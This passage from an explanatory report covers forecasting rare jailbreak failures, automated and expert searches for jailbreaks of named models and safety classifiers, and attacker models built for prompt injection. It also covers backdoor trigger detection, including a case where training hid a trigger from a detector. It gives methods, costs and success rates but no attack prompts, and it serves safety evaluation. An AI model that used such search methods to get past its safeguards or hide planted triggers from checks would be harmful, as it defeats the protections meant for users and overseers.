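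A renewed set of prompts can track progress only if it measures much the same thing as the old one. When Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues built a new set without any of the original prompts, it ranked the ten models in nearly the same order, reversing only 4 of the 45 possible pairs. A model that had merely memorised the old prompts would therefore gain little on the new ones. But a developer could run the same process to generate training data, and its model might then learn the style of the whole series.

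Renewal is least helpful for the rarest phrasings. The selection step favors prompts that work on several models, which makes sense for a benchmark meant to compare many models. But it tends to discard wordings that work on only one, and a phrasing-specific jailbreak may well depend on a single model's quirks. The process also used only English requests and attacks that produce readable text, and it can include a new type of attack only after someone has invented it. Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues stress that renewal doesn't replace red-teaming.

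A model could refuse every prompt in ten renewed sets and still fail on many, or even all, of the wordings the process never generates.

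## Can rare failures be forecast from tests that did not find them?

Rare failures can sometimes be forecast this way, because prompts that were refused in testing can still differ in how likely they are to draw a harmful answer. A tester may see a refusal both from a prompt that would draw a harmful answer once in 200 tries and from one that would do so once in a billion. The rule of three doesn't capture this difference because it uses only the number of harmless answers. Jones and colleagues instead measure the elicitation probability *p* of every test prompt, track how quickly the highest values rise as the test grows, and project that growth to the number of queries expected after release.

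The projection assumes that the highest values keep rising in the same way and that the test includes the same kinds of prompts as real use. It has worked fairly well where researchers could check it, but a rare phrasing unlike anything in the test breaks the second assumption.

### From ten near misses to a forecast

Let *Q*(*n*) be the elicitation probability that one prompt in *n* reaches or exceeds. In a test of 1,000 prompts, the highest elicitation probability is an estimate of *Q*(1,000) and the tenth highest is an estimate of *Q*(100). The developer wants to know *Q*(100,000) or *Q*(1 billion), which the test is too small to estimate directly.

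Most values of *p* are crowded together near zero, so the method first converts each one to a score,

*ψ* = −log(−log *p*),

which rises with *p* and spreads out the small values. The next step relies on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of many random draws approximately follows one of three families of distributions. Jones and colleagues assume that the scores belong to the Gumbel family. The share *S*(*ψ*) of prompts scoring above *ψ* then follows a straight line at the top end:

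log *S*(*ψ*) ≈ *aψ* + *b*.

They fit *a* and *b* to the ten highest scores in the test by ordinary least squares. Setting *S* to 1/*n* gives the score that one prompt in *n* should exceed,

*ψ*(*n*) = −(log *n* + *b*)/*a*,

and reversing the conversion gives *Q*(*n*) = exp(−exp(−*ψ*(*n*))). Their reason for choosing the Gumbel family is an analogy with the way a model's training error falls as computing power grows. It isn't a proof, so the case for the straight line rests on how well it fits.

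Because the line is straight, −log *p* for the worst prompt shrinks by the same proportion each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. If the top 1% of prompts in a test reach *p* = 0.0001 and the top 0.1% reach 0.001, then −log *p* in base 10 has fallen by a quarter, from 4 to 3. The forecast is that it will fall by a quarter of its current value with each further tenfold increase.

| Number of prompts | −log₁₀ *p* of the worst | *p* of the worst | Source |
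|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 0.0001 | Measured |
| 1,000 | 3 | 0.001 | Measured |
| 10,000 | 2.25 | 0.006 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1.69 | 0.02 | Forecast |
| 1 million | 1.27 | 0.05 | Forecast |

Small errors in the measurements become larger errors in the forecast. If the tester had measured 0.0005 for the top 0.1%, the forecast for 100,000 prompts would be about 0.006 instead of 0.02. Fitting ten points reduces this problem, but Jones and colleagues acknowledge that their forecasts are still sensitive to which prompts happen to be in the test.

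The projected values can be used to forecast three quantities. The first is worst-query risk, the highest *p* among *n* queries. Its forecast is *Q*(*n*), which in the example is 0.02 for 100,000 queries.

Behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose *p* exceeds a chosen threshold. It is the phrasing frequency *q*, with "works" defined as exceeding that threshold. The forecast is 1/*n*, where *n* is the value at which *Q*(*n*) equals the threshold. In the example, a threshold of 0.02 gives one query in 100,000, and a threshold of 0.5 gives about one in 100 billion.

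Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one harmful answer when each of *n* queries gets one answer:

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *pₙ*).

Aggregate risk, the chance that at least one query causes the failure, can be high even when worst-query risk is low. If 10,000 queries each have a 0.01% chance of causing it, the worst-query risk is 0.01%, but the aggregate risk is 63%.

### How accurate the forecasts were

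Jones and colleagues simulated an attacker seeking information about 19 dangerous substances, ten chemical and nine biological. For each substance, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without safety training wrote 100,000 queries, and the researchers removed those that already contained the key part of the answer. They divided the rest into small test sets and larger "deployment" sets, then checked whether the test sets could be used to predict the worst query in the deployment sets. They tested two 2024 models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku, each with and without safety training.

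The test sets had 100 to 1,000 queries and the deployment sets had 10,000 to 90,000, so the deployment sets were up to 900 times as large. Overall, 72% of forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true worst-query risk. For forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% did.

A log-normal model fitted for comparison used all the scores and so extrapolated from typical prompts. It underestimated the worst-query risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the method based on the ten highest scores. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a language model look safer than it is.

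The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so if 72% of forecasts were within one order, the rest must have been wrong by more than three on average. Errors this large matter less when the probabilities are tiny, as many of these were. A forecast of one in a trillion for a true value of one in a hundred million is wrong by four orders of magnitude, but both values are negligible for a single query. The average errors, measured as differences in probability, were all below 0.02.

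Jones and colleagues forecast behaviour frequency only when queries above the threshold were so rare that the test would not be expected to contain one. These forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of six or seven, while the log-normal model's were wrong by a factor of at least 2,000. They also used 1,000 queries to forecast aggregate risk for up to 500,000, with an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.5 for the log-normal model.

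In most of these experiments, the researchers calculated the probability that the model would produce one particular harmful sentence, or a key word within it, instead of collecting answers and judging them. This takes a single pass through the model, but it doesn't count any other way of giving the same information.

A smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku avoided that problem by drawing 100 or 500 answers to each of 10,000 queries and counting those that contained the key word anywhere. The forecast gave warning in 75% of the cases where the highest *p* was below 0.5 in the test and above 0.5 in deployment. Checking for a key word is still a crude measure, since an answer can contain it and be useless.

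The researchers also used forecasts to choose between a cheap and an expensive model for writing attack prompts. The forecasts picked the better model 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always picking the model that was more often better. Their accuracy rose to 79% when the two options differed by more than a factor of 100.

### Measuring very small probabilities

A forecast needs a value of *p* for each test prompt, and ordinary sampling usually puts the small ones at zero. Importance sampling gets round this by drawing answers from a different model that gives harmful ones more often, then correcting for the difference. If *U*(*o*) is the probability of answer *o* under the unsafe model and *P*(*o*) its probability under the model being tested, then

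*p* = E[*B*(*o*) × *P*(*o*)/*U*(*o*)],

where *B*(*o*) is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, and the average runs over answers from the unsafe model. Suppose 50 of 500 such answers are harmful, and each is 1,000 times as likely under the unsafe model as under the tested one. Each then counts as a thousandth of a harmful answer. Their total is 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives a *p* of 0.0001. Ordinary sampling would need about 10,000 answers to find even one.

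*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) introduced this kind of problem for language models, but Wu and Hilton varied the input instead of the answer. They estimated how often a random input would make a small model choose a particular next word or word fragment, for probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method could run the model 65,536 times, while the researchers used about 4.3 billion runs to find the true values. The models always chose their most likely output, so they were estimating a share of inputs, which is closer to *q* than to *p*.

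Importance sampling gave the best estimates, but when it samples inputs, it has to find one that triggers the output. If it finds none, the estimate is zero. Wu and Hilton therefore describe the task as at least as hard as searching for failures to train against. The method also requires a formula for the probability of every input. Wu and Hilton had one because they built their inputs from independent random pieces, but nobody has an exact formula for what millions of users will type.

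An alternative, activation extrapolation, does not need a triggering input. It records the model's internal activations on ordinary inputs, fits a distribution to them, and calculates how much of that distribution falls where the model would produce the rare output. It worked less well than importance sampling but better than ordinary sampling. Its weakness is that the fitted distribution may be wrong in the region that produces the rare output, where there are no observations.

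*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) combines the two ideas. Its method moves through the space of activations in stages, each closer to the rare output, and multiplies the chances of getting from one stage to the next. If each of six stages has a one-in-ten chance, the estimate is one in a million, and no one has to observe an event that rare directly. The method still depends on a fitted distribution of activations, and the tests used models with at most four layers, far smaller than any chatbot.

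Parulekar and Liu also found that the best method depended on how much each kind of mistake mattered. Their method often did best when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally. When underestimates counted much more, an older method that tends to overestimate could beat it. A developer deciding whether to release a model may reasonably prefer overestimates.

The most useful of these studies for real harmful requests is *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* by Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026). They made unsafe versions of five open models by shifting their activations away from refusal, then used importance sampling to estimate *p* for each prompt. This required 10 to 20 times fewer answers than ordinary sampling, and 500 answers were enough to estimate a *p* of around 0.0001.

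They also showed that checking one answer per request can miss many requests that a model sometimes answers harmfully. With randomness turned off, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 requests. With randomness on and 10,000 answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0%. For Olmo-3-7B, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%. With so many answers per request, even a very low rate of false alarms from the judge could inflate the higher figures.

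Angell and colleagues then had another model, Grok-3, write 25 paraphrases of each of 309 requests, without trying to get round the safeguards. They describe the paraphrases as generally equivalent in meaning, but the rewording often changed *p* by several orders of magnitude. For one request, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated *p* rose from about one in 8 million with the original wording to 0.28 with the most successful paraphrase. The smallest estimates are hard to confirm, because the 10,000 ordinary answers the researchers used as a check are too few to distinguish one in a million from one in a billion.

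In *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* (2026), Pernice and Aranguri blend the tested model with a copy whose tendency to refuse has been removed, measure how often the blends comply, and extrapolate to the tested model alone. On a logarithmic scale, compliance fell roughly in a straight line as the tested model's share of the blend increased. For example, if compliance is 30% with a 60% share, 3% with a 70% share and 0.3% with an 80% share, it should be about 0.003% for the tested model alone.

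The test used Qwen 3 4B and requests it had refused 100 times in a row. The method had to identify which requests the model would answer at least once in 100,000 attempts. It did as well as ordinary sampling with up to 30 times fewer sampled responses, and better than importance sampling. This shows that the method can rank prompts by risk, which is easier than estimating each value of *p* accurately. The straight line is also only an observation about one small model.

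Other techniques don't need a less safe model. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) uses a random walk that favours answers with the rare property. Angell and colleagues note that its experiments measured the readability of simple stories, so the method's value for finding harmful answers is untested.

Angell and colleagues' method and Pernice and Aranguri's both need access to the model's internals, which developers have and most outside testers don't. More importantly for phrasing-specific jailbreaks, both methods give a better estimate of *p* for a prompt the tester already has, but they don't supply the prompts.

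### Forecasting repeated attempts

Other forecasts concern attackers who keep trying. If the tester knows *p* for each request, the formula for ASR@*K* gives the share of requests that break within *K* attempts. But a request that has not broken after 100 attempts might have a *p* of one in 1,000 or one in a million, and the forecast depends on how common each case is.

If a single request has a fixed chance *p* of succeeding on each attempt, the chance that every attempt fails falls exponentially with the number of attempts. The average over many requests can fall much more slowly, because the easy requests break first and leave the hard ones. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) showed that this average follows a power law when enough requests have a *p* very close to zero. Under a power law, every tenfold increase in attempts cuts the share of unbroken requests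 by the same proportion. Llama 3 8B did not follow this pattern.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, turn the idea into a forecast. They assume that *p* varies between requests according to a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. If a tester has made *n* attempts at each request, the forecast for *N* attempts is

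ASR@*N* = 1 − (1 − ASR@*n*) × (*n*/*N*)^*α*,

where *α* comes from the fitted distribution. With an ASR@100 of 60% and an *α* of 0.3, each tenfold increase in attempts halves the unbroken share. The forecast is then 80% after 1,000 attempts and 90% after 10,000.

They tested this on 159 HarmBench requests with three attacks, two target models and two judges. Forecasts of ASR@1000 from 100 attempts were off by 1.66 percentage points on average. A simpler calculation, which takes each request's observed success rate as its true *p*, was off by 12.04 points. This method does badly because it assumes that if none of the 100 attempts at a request succeeded, none ever will.

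Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026) argue in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* that a strong attack can change the shape of the curve. They found that the share of requests that had not yet produced a failure declined slowly, following a power law, without added attack text, but fell exponentially in some models when that text was added. Their explanation is that weak attacks leave some requests almost perfectly safe, while a strong attack gives even the safest request some minimum chance of failure. The change was clear in Llama-3.2-3B, but a stronger commercial model still roughly followed a power law under attack.

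In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) disputes both the fixed power law and this account of the exponential decline. Biroli assumes a roughly log-normal spread of *p*, which has fewer extremely hard requests than a beta distribution, so the unbroken share falls increasingly faster than a power law. In a finite benchmark, the last part of the curve is exponential because only the hardest request is left once nearly all of them have broken, and the curve for a single request is always exponential.

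| Model | Assumption about *p* | Unbroken share after *N* attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | Beta distribution across requests | Proportional to *N*^−*α*, with *α* fixed |
| Halder and colleagues | Strong attacks put a minimum under *p* | Proportional to *N*^−*ν* × e^−*μN* |
| Biroli | Roughly log-normal distribution across requests | Falls faster than any fixed power of *N* |

Biroli tested the forecast on two small Qwen models with 400 AdvBench requests. Each attempt added random noise to the model's numerical representation of the prompt. The forecast used 100 variations of each request to predict the share of requests that would remain unbroken after 10,000 variations, with a relative error of about 23%. Feng and colleagues' formula was wrong by a factor of about 1.7 for one model and almost 2 for the other. When Biroli used smaller random subsets of the requests, the exponential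 part began earlier, as the simpler explanation predicts.

This supports Biroli's curve, with some reservations. The fit used 300 answers to each of the 100 variations, so it needed 30,000 answers per request to forecast the result of 10,000. That makes it more a test of the curve's shape than a way to save effort. The main judge was also poor. On one model, people agreed with it on only 14% of the answers it flagged as harmful, though the forecasts held up with a stricter judge. Because Biroli used random noise instead of attack text, the experiment doesn't directly test Halder and colleagues' claim about strong attacks.

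Feng and colleagues' model and Biroli's both assume that every request has some chance of getting past the safeguards, so both predict an ASR of 100% after enough attempts. If the safeguards reduce that chance, *p*, to exactly zero for some requests, the ASR will level off below 100%. A tester who has made 100 attempts can't tell which of these will happen.

These forecasts also depend on the requests with the lowest *p*, which are the most likely to remain unbroken after many attempts, whereas Jones and colleagues use the prompts with the highest *p* to estimate worst-query risk. A curve that predicts ASR@10,000 well may therefore give no useful estimate of the risk from the most dangerous phrasing. These models also treat attempts as independent, so they do not describe attackers who learn from refusals.

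### When the test and real use contain different prompts

Jones and colleagues assume that test queries and deployment queries are random draws from the same source. This was true by design in their experiments, because one model wrote all the queries for a given substance under the same instructions. They did not study what happens when the source changes, and they point out that real attackers may adapt and that people may use a model in new ways.

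The other successful checks have much the same limit. Angell and colleagues used 30% of their paraphrases to forecast the worst *p* in the other 70%. The forecast was accurate, but the split was random, so nearly every request had paraphrases in both sets. When Feng and colleagues fitted their curve to 80 of the 159 requests, the average error rose only from 1.7 to 2.1 points. But a random half of a benchmark resembles the other half, so this is weak evidence about requests from elsewhere. Feng and colleagues warn that their fitted values may change with a different set of requests. Pernice and Aranguri suggest that the pattern Jones and colleagues found may also reflect the spread of prompts in the dataset more than the behaviour of the model.

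Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested the forecast on real users' prompts from WildChat that were marked as toxic. They measured the probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. For all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters, the forecast of the highest probability was too low. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, they used a test set of 250 prompts to make a forecast for a deployment set of another 2,050, and the forecast was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low. The deployment set was only about eight times the size of the test set, and both were drawn at random from the same collection.

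Schwarzer and Niekum identify two ways the forecast can fail even with a shared source. First, the highest scores may not follow the straight line. If they rise faster than the line, the forecast will be too low, and if they level off, it will be too high. Second, the test may happen to miss a rare kind of prompt that the source contains, so the line describes only the other kinds. Random noise in the test scores usually pushes the forecast slightly upwards, which may hide some of these errors but won't reliably correct them.

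Their remedy is to train the model to reduce the forecast's error, using repeated splits of a large set of prompts into a small test set and a large deployment set. They allowed only changes that would lower a prompt's risk score, so that the model could not become more predictable by becoming more dangerous. In a game where the model had to keep a password secret, this cut the squared error by a factor of about 60, while training directly against leaks cut it by a factor of less than 6. On the toxic prompts, the error typically fell by a factor of about 3. The training also provides no direct information about phrasings missing from the large set.

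### Why an isolated phrasing defeats the forecast

Suppose a phrasing that jailbreaks the model has frequency *q*, and results on other prompts don't help predict it. If the test has *m* prompts and users send *N* queries after release, the forecast is likely to fail when *mq* is well below 1 and *Nq* is 1 or more, because the test will probably miss the phrasing and real use will probably include it. With 1,000 test prompts and a billion queries after release, this happens for any such phrasing with *q* between one in a billion and about one in 10,000.

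In the earlier example, the forecast for the worst of 100,000 prompts was 0.02. Two models could have exactly the same *p* on every ordinary prompt, while the second also has a phrasing that always works and appears in one query in 100,000. A test of 1,000 prompts would miss that phrasing 99% of the time, and the two models would then have identical scores and forecasts. Yet for the second model, there would be a 63% chance that 100,000 queries include one with a *p* of 1.

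A better curve can't solve this, because any method that uses only the test scores must make the same forecast for both models. Schwarzer and Niekum argue more generally that nobody can predict scores on rare inputs from scores on common ones if the common scores carry little information about the rare ones. The rule of three is less precise, but it still holds here if the test is a random sample, and the failure rate from the hidden phrasing is well below its upper bound.

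The forecast is more likely to work if the phrasing belongs to a region of partly successful wordings. Some test prompts may then land near the region and have a raised *p*, so the highest scores will start to rise before any prompt fails outright. Angell and colleagues' paraphrases are somewhat encouraging, because wordings that a tester would have recorded simply as refused differed in *p* by several orders of magnitude. The sharp boundary between refusing and answering that other studies have found may therefore result partly from drawing only a few answers to each prompt.

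It is still unclear how often rare phrasings have such neighbours. Angell and colleagues looked at only 25 ordinary paraphrases per request, so they were likely to find only the fairly common wordings that work. Safety classifiers may also hide differences in how close prompts came to failing. If a classifier blocks every answer to a prompt, *p* is zero however close the prompt came to getting through, and *ψ* has no finite value. A developer could use the classifier's internal score instead, since the forecast requires only a continuous measure of how close each prompt came to failing.

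Developers can test the assumption before relying on it. They could leave out one family of wordings at a time, make a forecast from the rest, and check whether the forecast covers the highest *p* in the omitted family. If it fails for several families, they have good reason to distrust forecasts for families nobody has thought of, but success would show only that the method works for families they could name.

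Jones and colleagues also suggest updating the forecast after release, using the highest *p* seen so far as a running measure of danger. This would help account for changes in what people ask. It could also give early warning of a jailbreak that users approach through near misses, but not of a phrasing that works the first time someone types it.

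## How much search does it take to find a working phrasing?

Finding a working phrasing can take one attempt or several hundred thousand, depending on the model, what the searcher already knows and how much they can learn from each failure. Random sampling uses neither prior knowledge nor feedback, so if a working phrasing turns up with frequency *q*, finding it takes about 1/*q* attempts on average.

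The earlier request has ten places where the writer can choose among five expressions, which gives about 9.8 million wordings. If only one of them works, someone choosing at random would need about 9.8 million attempts on average. An expert who could rule out three of the five options in every place would have 2¹⁰, or 1,024, wordings to try. Someone who could see whether each change brought the model closer to answering could settle the places one at a time, in at most 50 attempts.

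Both shortcuts can fail. If the expert rules out an expression that the working phrasing needs, none of the 1,024 will succeed. If the model refuses every wrong wording in the same way, the searcher learns nothing from the failures and has to go back to guessing.

### What expertise adds to random sampling

In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) compared random and expert-built jailbreaks for FAR.AI. They collected 67 jailbreak building blocks, mostly from public sources, and these can be combined in more than 100 million valid ways. They drew 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red-teamer assembled another 500 from the same blocks. They tried all 1,500 on four leading models, using harmful requests about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear, explosive and cyber threats.

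A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it drew harmful answers to at least 75% of the 72 requests in any one of these five domains. To save money, the researchers first tried each combination on eight requests per domain and stopped testing it in any domain where fewer than four succeeded. They tried the remaining combinations on 24 more requests before using the full set.

| Model | Random combinations that worked (of 1,000) | Expert combinations that worked (of 500) | Average cost of finding one at random |
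|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77%) | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46%) | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

The expert's combinations were about 12 times as likely to work on Grok 4.5 as random ones, and about 26 times as likely on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Someone sampling at random would need to try about 16 combinations on average to break Grok and 56 to break Gemini, but only one or two from the expert's list.

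Expert and random combinations tended to succeed in the same domains, with a rank correlation of 0.93 across the two weaker models. Timm and colleagues conclude that expertise makes attacks more effective against weaknesses that random search already finds. But the expert had to use the same building blocks and spread the 500 combinations evenly over the same 23 basic strategies, so there was little opportunity to discover a different kind of weakness.

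The dollar figures are the money spent on queries divided by the number of jailbreaks found. Timm and colleagues also estimated the cost for an attacker who tests one combination at a time and stops at the first confirmed success. Depending on the domain, these estimates range from $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5 and from $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, excluding biology, where random search found nothing. For cyber attacks on Grok 4.5, the choice of method changes the cost from $24, the figure in FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), to $206 for the one-at-a-time attacker. Both figures assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's toolkit.

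The announcement also describes the $58 attack as working in every domain. The technical report doesn't support this, since its criterion required success in only one domain and it recorded no universal jailbreak of Grok 4.5 in biology.

The leaderboard is indirect evidence about phrasing-specific jailbreaks, because its combinations differ in much more than wording and its first stage discards anything that works on only one or two requests.

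### People searching by hand

Human red-teamers can change anything about a prompt. They can read a refusal, guess what caused it and adjust the next request. They are limited mainly by how fast they work and what they think to try.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests the safeguards of leading AI companies. Its paper *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reports that Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers had withstood more than 3,700 hours of human red-teaming, with only one fully successful attack. According to Anthropic's figures, testers of its newer classifiers made about two attempts a minute.

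Once people have found an attack, others can reuse it with almost no search. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* takes its attacks from public red-teaming competitions. In November 2026, it put the chance that a single attempt gets help with chemical weapons at 5.7% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. These averages don't show how much repeating an attack would help, because repetition helps only when the same attack sometimes works and sometimes fails.

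People and automated methods also miss different attacks. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) note in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* that people often fail to find unnatural inputs that numerical optimisation uncovers. Automated methods have missed some strategies that people discovered and that worked on many models.

### Models that propose and revise prompts

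An attacker model can work much as a person does, writing a prompt, reading the reply and a judge's score, and revising the prompt. This is faster than human red-teaming, but OpenAI reported in 2024 that automated red-teamers often repeated known strategies or produced new ones that didn't work.

Panfilov and colleagues studied how much the attacker's ability matters. They removed the safety training from 22 open models so they would act as attackers, then tested more than 600 pairings with 29 target models. For each pairing, they took the highest attack success rate (ASR) that any of four methods achieved on 50 harmful requests, with up to 25 attempts at each request.

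Success depended on the gap between the two models' scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. If *a* is the attacker's score and *t* the target's, the typical relationship was

logit(ASR) = 1.73 × [logit(*a*) − logit(*t*)] − 0.79,

where logit(*x*) = log(*x*/(1 − *x*)). For a target that scores 80%, the formula predicts an ASR of 8% for an attacker that scores 60%, 31% for one that scores 80%, and 65% for one that scores 90%. A red team that uses a weak attacker model may therefore find very little on a target that a stronger attacker would break often.

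The curve is only a rough guide to any one model. Four early Llama models resisted attacks much better than their scores predicted, probably because of heavier safety training. Panfilov and colleagues also use the curve to forecast that human red-teaming will become less effective as models improve, but they represent a person by a single test score of 89.8%. People can apply what they learn from one request to the next, which the four methods in the study don't do.

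A developer can also train a model specifically to attack other models. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes one that learned by playing against a group of defender models. Training rewarded GPT-Red for causing failures and the defenders for resisting attacks and completing their tasks. This used as much computing power as some of OpenAI's largest post-training runs, so most of the computation for the search happened before the first attack on a new target.

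GPT-Red specialises in prompt injection, which means placing instructions in an email, web page or file that another AI system will read while working. This differs from a jailbreak because the system's user hasn't asked for anything harmful, but the attacker still has to find text that works. In scenarios it wasn't trained on, GPT-Red broke GPT-5.1 in 84% of cases, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. The post doesn't give the time or number of attempts on either side, so part of the gap may come from unequal effort.

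OpenAI then trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks. The resulting model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. That is a large improvement, but it measures resistance to the attacker used in training.

### Numerical optimisation over text

In numerical optimisation, a computer makes small changes to a piece of text and keeps those that improve a score, such as the probability that the model starts its reply by agreeing. With access to the model's internals, it can estimate which changes are likely to help before trying them. The search fails when no small change improves the score, or when the score rises but the answers remain useless.

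An attacker can't see the internals of a commercial product. They may learn only whether a safety classifier blocked the input, and if it blocks every attempt, they can't tell which one came closest to getting through. UK AISI built an automated search that works with only this feedback and tested it on harmful biology questions that the search hadn't used.

Against Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, the search took about 660,000 queries and $330. It raised the average score for harmful detail in the answers from 0% to 25.5%, and basic additional prompting raised it to 68%. Against the input classifier for OpenAI's GPT-5, the search took about 800,000 queries and $210, and the average score reached 75.6%. Generating text at random failed entirely, even against basic classifiers.

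At two attempts a minute, a person would need more than 5,000 hours to type 660,000 queries. The low price doesn't include months of development, and a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce the attack even with UK AISI's help. UK AISI used accounts that the companies had exempted from bans. An ordinary account that set off the classifier so often would probably have been banned. The search targeted only the classifiers, and UK AISI got past the models' own refusals with a simple jailbreak that people had found. Both companies have since developed countermeasures.

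| Search | Attempts | Cost of queries | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, against Anthropic's newer classifiers | 198,000 in 1,700 hours | – | One high-risk vulnerability |
| UK AISI, against Constitutional Classifiers | 660,000 | $330 | A universal jailbreak |
| UK AISI, against GPT-5's input classifier | 800,000 | $210 | A universal jailbreak |
| Timm and colleagues, random combinations, against Grok 4.5 | At least 40,000 | About $3,700 | 63 universal jailbreaks |
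| Timm and colleagues, random combinations, against Gemini 3.1 Pro | At least 40,000 | About $5,000 | 18 universal jailbreaks |
| Timm and colleagues, all combinations, against Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | At least 60,000 each | – | None |

The attempt counts for Timm and colleagues are the number of combinations multiplied by the 40 requests in their first stage. Each of their queries cost far more than one of UK AISI's, probably because they paid for full answers from models set to reason at length. The amount spent is therefore a poor measure, on its own, of how thoroughly someone has searched.

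### When a search finds nothing

A failed search doesn't prove that no jailbreak exists. Lin, Suri and colleagues (2025) make this point in *LLM Jailbreak Oracle* about a related search for harmful answers that a model could give to one fixed prompt. With ten options at each step, there are 10²⁰ possible 20-step answers. Ordinary sampling keeps returning the likely ones, which are mostly refusals in a model with safety training. Their algorithm deliberately searches less likely answers, but they still treat a negative result as provisional and limited by the search's budget.

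The leaderboard's finding for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol has the same kind of limits. The testers had a budget of 1,500 combinations and stopped at the end of the list. They used ordinary paid access to the companies' APIs and sent each combination as one message, sometimes with scripted follow-ups. They left out methods that learn from the target's replies, because running one for every combination and request would have cost too much. FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, says in The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that this is deliberately not the hardest possible test.

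By the rule of three, finding no universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations means that at most about 0.3% of all combinations are universal jailbreaks. There are more than 100 million combinations, so 300,000 of them could still be universal jailbreaks. Timm and colleagues convert this bound into dollars, estimating with 95% confidence that an attacker using their method would have to spend at least $14,200 to find a universal jailbreak, if one exists. This figure is the same for every model and domain where random search found nothing, so it can't show which of them is safest. It also isn't a minimum for attackers who learn from refusals. UK AISI, which uses methods that learn from refusals, reports finding jailbreaks for every model it has tested.

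The judge could also have missed some successes. It missed 23.6% of the harmful answers that people identified, and 33% of those about biology. If it missed a third of every biology jailbreak's successes, a jailbreak that always worked would score about 67%, below the 75% threshold. The miss rate must vary between jailbreaks, because ten of the expert's combinations passed in biology on the older Grok 4.3. There is less reason to suspect missed successes on the stronger models, because when people reviewed 200 answers from two of their predecessors, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, they confirmed none as harmful.

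### Planted triggers as a test with a known answer

The results of searches for planted triggers vary enormously with the search method and the effort put into hiding the trigger.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) reviews earlier attempts to recover planted triggers. In the Trojan Detection Challenge, a public competition, methods that optimised text reached a recall of about 0.16, where 1 would mean recovering every trigger. Picking sentences at random did about as well. Another method, which trained a model to read a suspect model's weights, recovered none of 100 triggers.

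A scanner that Microsoft (2026) announced in February did much better. According to Khilar, it detected 36 of 41 models with planted triggers. AI News reports that it flagged none of the 13 clean models and, in a harder test on models trained to write insecure code, reconstructed working triggers for most of them. It works best on fixed phrases, and triggers that depend on context may be harder to reconstruct.

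Khilar's method compares the suspect model's weights with those of the version from before the trigger was planted, without running the model. It uses a few clean models to learn which changes are normal, then ranks every word or word fragment in the vocabulary (49,152 in one model) by how unusually the changes affect it. In all 14 ordinary cases, the top-ranked item was part of the trigger. However, that result is compatible with a miss rate of up to 19%, and the models were tiny by current standards.

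Khilar then tried to defeat the method. When the trigger was hidden in one way, the method recovered it in 0 of 16 models. When the model was trained to keep the method's own score low, the method recovered the trigger in 0 of 8, though the trigger still worked every time. A high recovery rate when nobody is trying to evade a particular tool is therefore weak evidence that the tool will work against someone who is.

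Recovering the planted trigger phrase is also different from finding a phrase that works, and *ContextBench* (2025) scores the two separately. A tool that finds one word of a three-word trigger gets a third of the credit for recovery. A second score measures whether the tool's text causes the planted behaviour. The tools' text did cause some of that behaviour, but less reliably than the real triggers.

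Phrases similar to a planted trigger usually work too. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the planted ones also drew harmful answers, and that the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference. Counting only exact matches therefore understates a search's success.

Prompts close to a trigger can also help testers find its general subject. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) trained a clean model to copy a suspect model's internal activations on ordinary prompts, then looked for other prompts on which the two still differed. One suspect model reacted to obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter. On one measure, prompts that set off the behaviour scored 204 standard deviations above ordinary prompts, and near misses scored 3.7 above. The near misses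 stood out enough to suggest the subject of the trigger, but not its wording. The researchers had deliberately included a few groups of prompts close to the triggers, and a pool without them might have given fewer clues.

### Why planted triggers may differ from natural ones

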